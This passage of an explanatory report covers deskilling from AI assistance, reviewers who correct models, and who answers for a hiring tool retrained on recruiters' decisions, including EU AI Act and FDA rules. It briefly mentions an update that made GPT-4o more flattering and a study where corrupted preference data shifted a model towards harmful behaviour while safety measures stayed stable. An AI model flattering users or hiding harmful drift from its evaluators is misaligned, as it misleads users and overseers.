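People who asked for explanations learned about as much as the group without AI, or more. But they chose their own approach, and people who ask good questions may learn faster anyway. Each row covers only two to seven people, so the exact scores are unreliable. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the quiz scores, so extra work doesn't help unless it involves thinking.

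The programmers were receiving help, and their reactions didn't train the assistant. In the lowest-scoring group, the assistant did the correcting.

Later studies also suggest that how people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with the option to ask for its help, and then without it again. They asked more often when help cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final phase. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. Neither study proves that using AI caused the difference, because weaker or less motivated people may use it more.

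These short experiments also can't show what happens over a career. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies' usage records cover many people but don't show what those people could do without AI.

### Reviewing an agent's edits

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to testing the corrector's role. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page with one of two AI tools. One, an agent, edited the code directly, so the students mostly wrote instructions and reviewed its edits. The other, a chatbot, gave only short, generic examples, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent didn't learn from the students, but they could accept, reject or rewrite its edits, much as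 people do when a system learns from their corrections.

Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then answered questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. They did much worse on these questions than the chatbot group, by over 0.8 standard deviations.

Next, everyone had to add features to their own page, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. The agent group started with better code, which made up for understanding it less. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the starting code, the agent group did worse.

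Careful reviewing went with better understanding. Students who approved the agent's edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through by typing the next instruction. The file-by-file reviewers still scored below the chatbot group's average, although they had started with more knowledge than other agent users. Students who rejected edits or changed them by hand scored 66%, no better than those who clicked "Accept All", so correcting edits did not obviously teach them the code. These groups are small and overlap, and the students chose how to review.

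The study measured whether people understood a program they had just made, not whether they had lost a general ability to program. The students noticed the difference in their understanding but still preferred the agent. One rarely reviewed its edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

### Junior designers and first ideas

A common worry in design is that juniors who spend their time ranking and annotating a model's pages won't learn to compose a page themselves. This is plausible, because ranking was only a small part of the normal work of the designers in Wu and colleagues' study. But the studies by Chan, Ou, Wu and their respective colleagues don't show whether it is true, because they measured the designs that people made or the models they trained, and didn't test what participants could later design unaided.

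Some evidence comes from other creative work. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite research in which people who had used a language model for creative tasks were less creative when they later worked without it. They also cite an experiment in which a model asked people questions to draw out their own ideas. This approach preserved the quality of the ideas and people's sense of ownership, but felt like more effort.

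The second worry is fixation, in which a designer sees one finished page and makes only small changes to it. The evidence that suggestions sway labellers makes this believable. However, people also fixate without a machine, as some novices who worked alone in Chan and colleagues' experiment did. Showing several different options may reduce fixation, and showing a single polished page may increase it, but that experiment didn't compare the two.

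### Practice without the model

Reviewers can keep a skill in use by recording their own answer before they see the model's. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying such "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept a machine's answer, but didn't test any. Shen and Tamkin cite a 2021 paper by Zana Buçinca and others, which reported that these techniques can reduce overreliance on AI. Less overreliance helps at the moment of decision, but it doesn't show that people keep their skill for longer.

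If an office tests its model by having reviewers label a sample of cases without seeing the model's output, the reviewers already get some of this practice. The office could also use those labels to check whether each reviewer's unaided accuracy is falling. A decline makes the reviewer's corrections less useful as training data, so the office should find out before it trains on many more of them.

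Regular work without AI is the obvious remedy, but it may not always be enough. In the Polish study, doctors still performed 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If detection fell because they lost skill, alternating days with and without AI didn't prevent that loss. The Norwegian results are consistent with longer breaks from AI working better, but neither study compared schedules.

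Telling people how they are using AI may also help. Maier and colleagues had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave general guidance unless they asked for the full answer. Between problems, some people saw a message describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The message cut the odds of asking for a full answer by 53% and improved scores on a later test without AI. Someone who would otherwise have got half the test right would get about 60% right.

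The researchers also tried rewarding participants for using less help. A correct answer earned ten points with no help or only general guidance, five with an intermediate result, and one with the full answer. The reward had no clear effect on requests for help or test scores. The participants were learners rather than reviewers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the message would still work after a hundred repetitions.

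### Systems that teach the people who correct them

A model's explanation teaches little if the person only reads it. Maier and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a method they have never applied. They describe a field experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did better in mathematics practice but worse in the exam that followed. A version that gave hints and withheld full answers prevented the loss. However, withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and others may get the answer elsewhere.

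*Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a more encouraging trial, in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than classmates taught through active-learning exercises. The tutor was designed to make students complete the reasoning themselves. A review tool could likewise ask reviewers to find faults themselves before it points any out. It could also tell them later which faults they had missed. Berger and colleagues found that this kind of feedback was associated with better human-AI decisions.

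In *reciprocal human-machine learning*, the person and the model are both supposed to learn from each correction. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (2023) describes Fusion, a system for sorting messages from online forums about drug trafficking and hacking. An expert and a model exchange feedback on how to classify the messages, and both revise their criteria for each category. The researchers developed Fusion through two case studies, then ran two experiments that tracked both the people's and the model's learning over eight rounds. Tracking both is the right approach, because a system could be labeled reciprocal even if only the model improved.

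People made large gains in Gravity Spy, a project whose volunteers classify "glitches", bursts of noise in the data from gravitational-wave detectors. A model gives beginners the examples it is confident about and sends the ambiguous ones to experienced volunteers. *The future of hepatology* reports that volunteers with this guidance reached 95% accuracy, compared with 60% for a control group, and classified nearly twice as many glitches. They also corrected the model's errors and flagged unfamiliar types of glitch, which the project added to the model's training data.

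Gravity Spy's volunteers were correcting a model that learned from them, unlike the doctors and programmers in the other studies, and they gained a new skill while doing it. But the control group lacked the guided training, so the comparison shows the value of giving people cases in a sensible order but doesn't isolate the effect of correcting. Classifying glitches also requires only recognition, while a programmer or an architect has to produce something and would still need practice at that.

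## Who answers for a model that its users have taught?

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and 4,000 recruiters at its client firms use it. The company retrains the model every month, with a reward of 1 for each applicant a recruiter invites to an interview and 0 for everyone else. The recruiters invite 30% of applicants with unbroken careers, but only 24% of similar applicants who took a year or two off, often because of illness or a new baby. The model therefore learns to rank people with career gaps lower. An accountant returning from parental leave applies for a job she could do well. The tool ranks her 140th out of 300, and a recruiter approves a shortlist of 20 without opening her application.

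As with the programmers who wanted long comments in their code, training exaggerates a difference in people's reactions. If two applicants are otherwise equal, the one with the gap now always ranks lower, and recruiters see too few such applicants to correct the model.

A single recruiter would struggle to notice the bias. One who considers 50 such applicants a year would invite about 12, compared with 15 under equal treatment, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The company's 200,000 records on applicants with gaps would make the pattern obvious, but only if someone looked for it.

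| Party | What they could know | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The 4,000 recruiters | Their own decisions | Their own decisions |
| The recruiter who approved the shortlist | As many applications as they had time to read | This shortlist |
| The employer | How its own applicants fared, and how long reviews take | Reviewers' time, the tool's settings, whether to use it at all |
| The software company | The pattern across all its clients | The reward, the training data, the release |
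| The applicant | That nobody invited her | Almost nothing |

### Developer, employer or reviewer?

The main argument for holding the developer responsible is that it decided what the feedback meant. When a recruiter passed over an applicant for one job, the developer chose to treat that decision as evidence about similar applicants everywhere, and released the result to all its clients. But clients can change a tool too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a personnel department that adjusts a hiring tool's scoring weights and shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. This can change the tool's risks without any new code or training data, and the developer may never hear about it.

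The employer chose the tool, benefits from it and decides how much time recruiters get. It can also check how the tool treats its own applicants. But it can't inspect other clients' feedback and may have little say over updates. In another of Schnurr's examples, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

The recruiter who approved the shortlist was the last person who could have prevented the harm. That is a good reason to blame the recruiter only if they had the time, information and authority to find the mistake.

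Sharing responsibility fits the facts best, but it can leave nobody answerable. *The Centaur and the Minotaur*, by Ramalingam, Hunter and Drew, describes this problem in design work, where an AI model generates a design, a designer reviews it and a stakeholder approves it, yet nobody has decided what the design should do or for whom. In one case, a project's sponsor received an AI summary of user interviews before seeing the lead researcher's own analysis. The researcher then had to justify disagreeing with the summary, which felt defensive. The team fixed this by having people form their own judgement before seeing the AI's output.

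Shared responsibility works better when each party has a specific duty that others can check. The software company could be responsible for finding patterns across its clients, the employer for giving reviewers enough time and testing the tool on its own applicants, and the recruiter for the applications they could reasonably have read. The other recruiters would still answer for any discrimination in their own hiring, but it would be unfair to blame them for what the company taught its model from their decisions, unless they had tried to corrupt the model.

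### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can be blamed for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. News reports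 focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver may have been watching a video, and so probably deserved some of the blame, but Elish argues that the person nearest to a failure can get far more than their share of it.

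The recruiter in the example could be in a similar position. If the employer allows an hour for 300 applications and reading one properly takes two minutes, the recruiter can read only 30. If the tool has badly misjudged 12 of the 300 applicants, a random 30 would include only about one of them. The recruiter's approval still covers the whole list, and the company may then train the model on that approval as if the recruiter had considered everyone. The recruiter could then get the blame both for the decision and for teaching the model to repeat it.

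A reviewer who has ten minutes per application but clicks "approve" without reading is in a different position. The employer's records of time allowed and time spent would help distinguish the two.

Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation machine to give several patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work. Bias in a hiring tool also tends to emerge slowly, which might protect the recruiter. But the Therac-25 had plainly malfunctioned, while the hiring tool did what it was rewarded for, so it is easier to call the tool sound and blame the recruiter. Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea about public blame, so they don't show how often operators are blamed or how a court would rule.

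### What the EU requires of people and feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and many medical devices. These rules wouldn't normally apply to a code editor, a document archive or a general chatbot, which means much of the commercial learning from users falls outside them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight. The provider, usually the developer, must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

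- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't set a minimum time per case. A recruiter with 12 seconds per case can have an override button and a warning about automation bias and still be unable to catch most mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. It also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

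Article 14 also covers overriding an output but leaves open whether the override should change the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of a high-risk system that continues to learn after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops.

The ranking tool has this problem because its biased lists determine which applicants recruiters consider next. One remedy would be to add a few random lower-ranked applicants to each list, without marking them. But Article 15 doesn't specify a remedy, a way to measure the loop or an acceptable level of risk. It also leaves unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if the company retrains it in monthly batches. Monthly retraining can create the same loop as instant updates, so exempting it would be odd.

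Employers may need sensitive data to find such a bias. For example, an employer would need health data, which EU law restricts, to check whether the tool penalises people who have been ill. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, subject to safeguards. It mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

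The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, so Articles 14 and 15 don't yet apply. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission can limit some of the requirements where other EU laws give equivalent protection.

Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether years of routine retraining would count as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a company has a reason to launch its hiring tool before December 2027 and let users teach it afterwards.

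### Approving changes before they happen

High-risk systems must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. Schnurr explains that a change is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment.

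This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A plan to "retrain monthly on recruiters' decisions" would cover the biased update, but one that also limits how much a career gap may affect an applicant's rank would not. Schnurr asks for guidance on where to draw the line, with examples of changes on both sides. He lists training on new human feedback among the changes that may alter a system's risks.

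An employer that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties, so one that retrains a hiring tool on its recruiters' corrections could become legally responsible for the result. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new one technical documentation, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. A company that sells a general chatbot can avoid this duty by clearly stating that clients may not turn it into a high-risk system.

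Approving each system separately can miss problems in how they work together. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one model estimates patients' surgical risk, and two others use that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses and to decide when to alert ward staff. The first model's maker releases an update that follows its approved plan and makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two models were tested with the old estimates, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them and each maker may have followed the rules. The hospital is best placed to test the three models together, but it needs to hear about the update in time.

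The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also approves some changes in advance. Congress gave it clear authority to do so in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. The guidance recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to test each one.
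2. A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. For a device that marks polyps during a colonoscopy, a plan might allow retraining every three months on images that doctors have corrected, and require every new version to find at least 95% of the polyps in a fixed test set before it is released under the plan.

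The plan depends on a reliable test, so the manufacturer needs some test labels from doctors who haven't seen the device's marks. The guidance is non-binding, applies only to medical devices, and doesn't settle how a manufacturer, a hospital and a doctor should share the blame when a patient is harmed.

A 2024 EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and lists a product's ability to keep learning among the factors courts should consider in deciding whether it is defective. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the accountant who missed an interview would have to rely on discrimination law.

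### Records that would settle an argument

To find out how the accountant came to be ranked 140th, an investigator would need four kinds of record:

- Feedback: who gave each signal, when, which version of the model they were using, what it showed them and how long they spent.
- Training: which signals went into each version, which ones the company left out, and the reward formula.
- Release: the test results, any objections, and the name of the person who approved the update.
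- Use: which version ranked each applicant, along with a working copy of every earlier version.

With these, the investigator could take 1,000 old applications, add a career gap to each and run both sets through every version. If the gap lowered applicants by an average of two places in the June version and 60 in the July version, the investigator would know to look at what changed in July. The company could also restore the June version while it worked on a repair. It should practise restoring old versions beforehand, because even OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o more flattering.

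The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a bias that builds up over a year of retraining. Providers must also keep the technical documentation for ten years, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a log that links each piece of feedback to the model version it trained.

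A recital to the Act lists the risks of systems that keep learning as one reason to monitor them after release. Under the same recital, providers should also report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The hiring tool's pattern might qualify as a serious incident, but someone has to notice it before the provider can report it.

Release tests can miss a problem even when the company keeps the results. Samu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people's preference rankings were deliberately corrupted. The usual measures of a model's safety could stay stable while its behaviour shifted towards harmful patterns.

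Detailed logs also let employers monitor reviewers, because a record of every click and pause shows how fast each employee works and how often they are wrong. An employer could replace names with codes and restrict who can look up the names. Ramalingam and colleagues call for an "auditable trail of intentions", meaning that designers can explain why they made their decisions. That would help a recruiter more than a log that shows only who clicked "approve".

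### One correction among 100,000

The bias is fairly easy to trace to July's update but much harder to trace to one recruiter's decision. The obvious test is to retrain the model without that decision and see whether the accountant's rank changes. If the update used 100,000 decisions and each retraining took five hours, testing each one in turn would take 57 years.

Researchers can estimate the answer without retraining. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied a method from statistics, *influence functions*, to modern machine learning in 2017. If s is the score the model gives the accountant, removing one training example z changes it by roughly

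(1/n) × ∇s · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, which shows how that example pushes on each weight. H describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights change, and H⁻¹ converts the push into an estimated movement of the weights. ∇s shows how much that movement would change the accountant's score. For a model with a billion weights, H contains a billion billion numbers, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula assumes that removing the example would move the weights only slightly and that training had settled at a minimum, which is often untrue of large networks.

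Even a perfect calculation of each decision's influence might not identify anyone as responsible. If 5,000 similar decisions by recruiters taught the model to penalise employment gaps, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, although removing all 5,000 would fix the problem. Under a legal test based on whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's act, no recruiter would be responsible.

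Repeated updates make the question harder, because a decision in March affects whom recruiters see in May, and nobody can tell from the logs what feedback they would have given if that decision had been different.

Testing groups of decisions is more practical. The company could retrain the July version without one client's feedback, without hurried approvals, or with a different reward. Each test needs only one retraining, and the result is more useful because it identifies something the company can change.

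### What people agree to when they correct a tool

People can be responsible for teaching a model only if they know they are doing it, and often they can learn this only from the terms of service. In late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic could train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opted out. By default, neither trained on data from its business products. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training, and usually for 30 days if not. Cursor's privacy mode ruled out training on a user's code. With it off, the company could train on prompts, code snippets and actions in the editor.

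Rating an answer could override a user's choice to opt out of training. Under OpenAI's policy, the company might train on the whole conversation if a user who had opted out gave feedback. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar exception. A lawyer who opted out and then clicked thumbs-down on a poor summary could therefore have let the company train on the document under discussion, which few people would expect from a button that seems only to register disapproval.

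Companies change these terms, and opting out later doesn't undo earlier training. When Anthropic introduced its new terms in 2025, it said switching the setting off would stop future training on a user's conversations but wouldn't remove those conversations from models it had already trained.

Users usually keep whatever rights they have in their own text, but this gives professionals little protection. Copyright generally covers the wording of a contract or the look of a page, but not the habits of judgement behind them. A model can copy none of an experienced editor's sentences and still learn that the editor always cuts the second paragraph. Even a small amount of expert correction can be valuable. The most effective feedback for training Apple's page-writing model was just 181 annotated sketches by professional designers.

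The professional may also have no right to share the material. An accountant who corrects a model's reading of an invoice is sharing a client's data, so the accountant's consent isn't enough if the client's contract forbids sharing. In a company account, the employer normally chooses the settings, and an employee may have no separate way to refuse.

A firm can negotiate to keep its data out of training, to get a model that learns only from its own staff and is used only by them, or to be paid. A translation agency, for example, might accept a tool that learns its translators' preferred terms but refuse to let the vendor train a shared model on their edits. If the vendor trained a shared model, rival agencies could rent it, and the translators who had helped improve it could have to compete with it for work.
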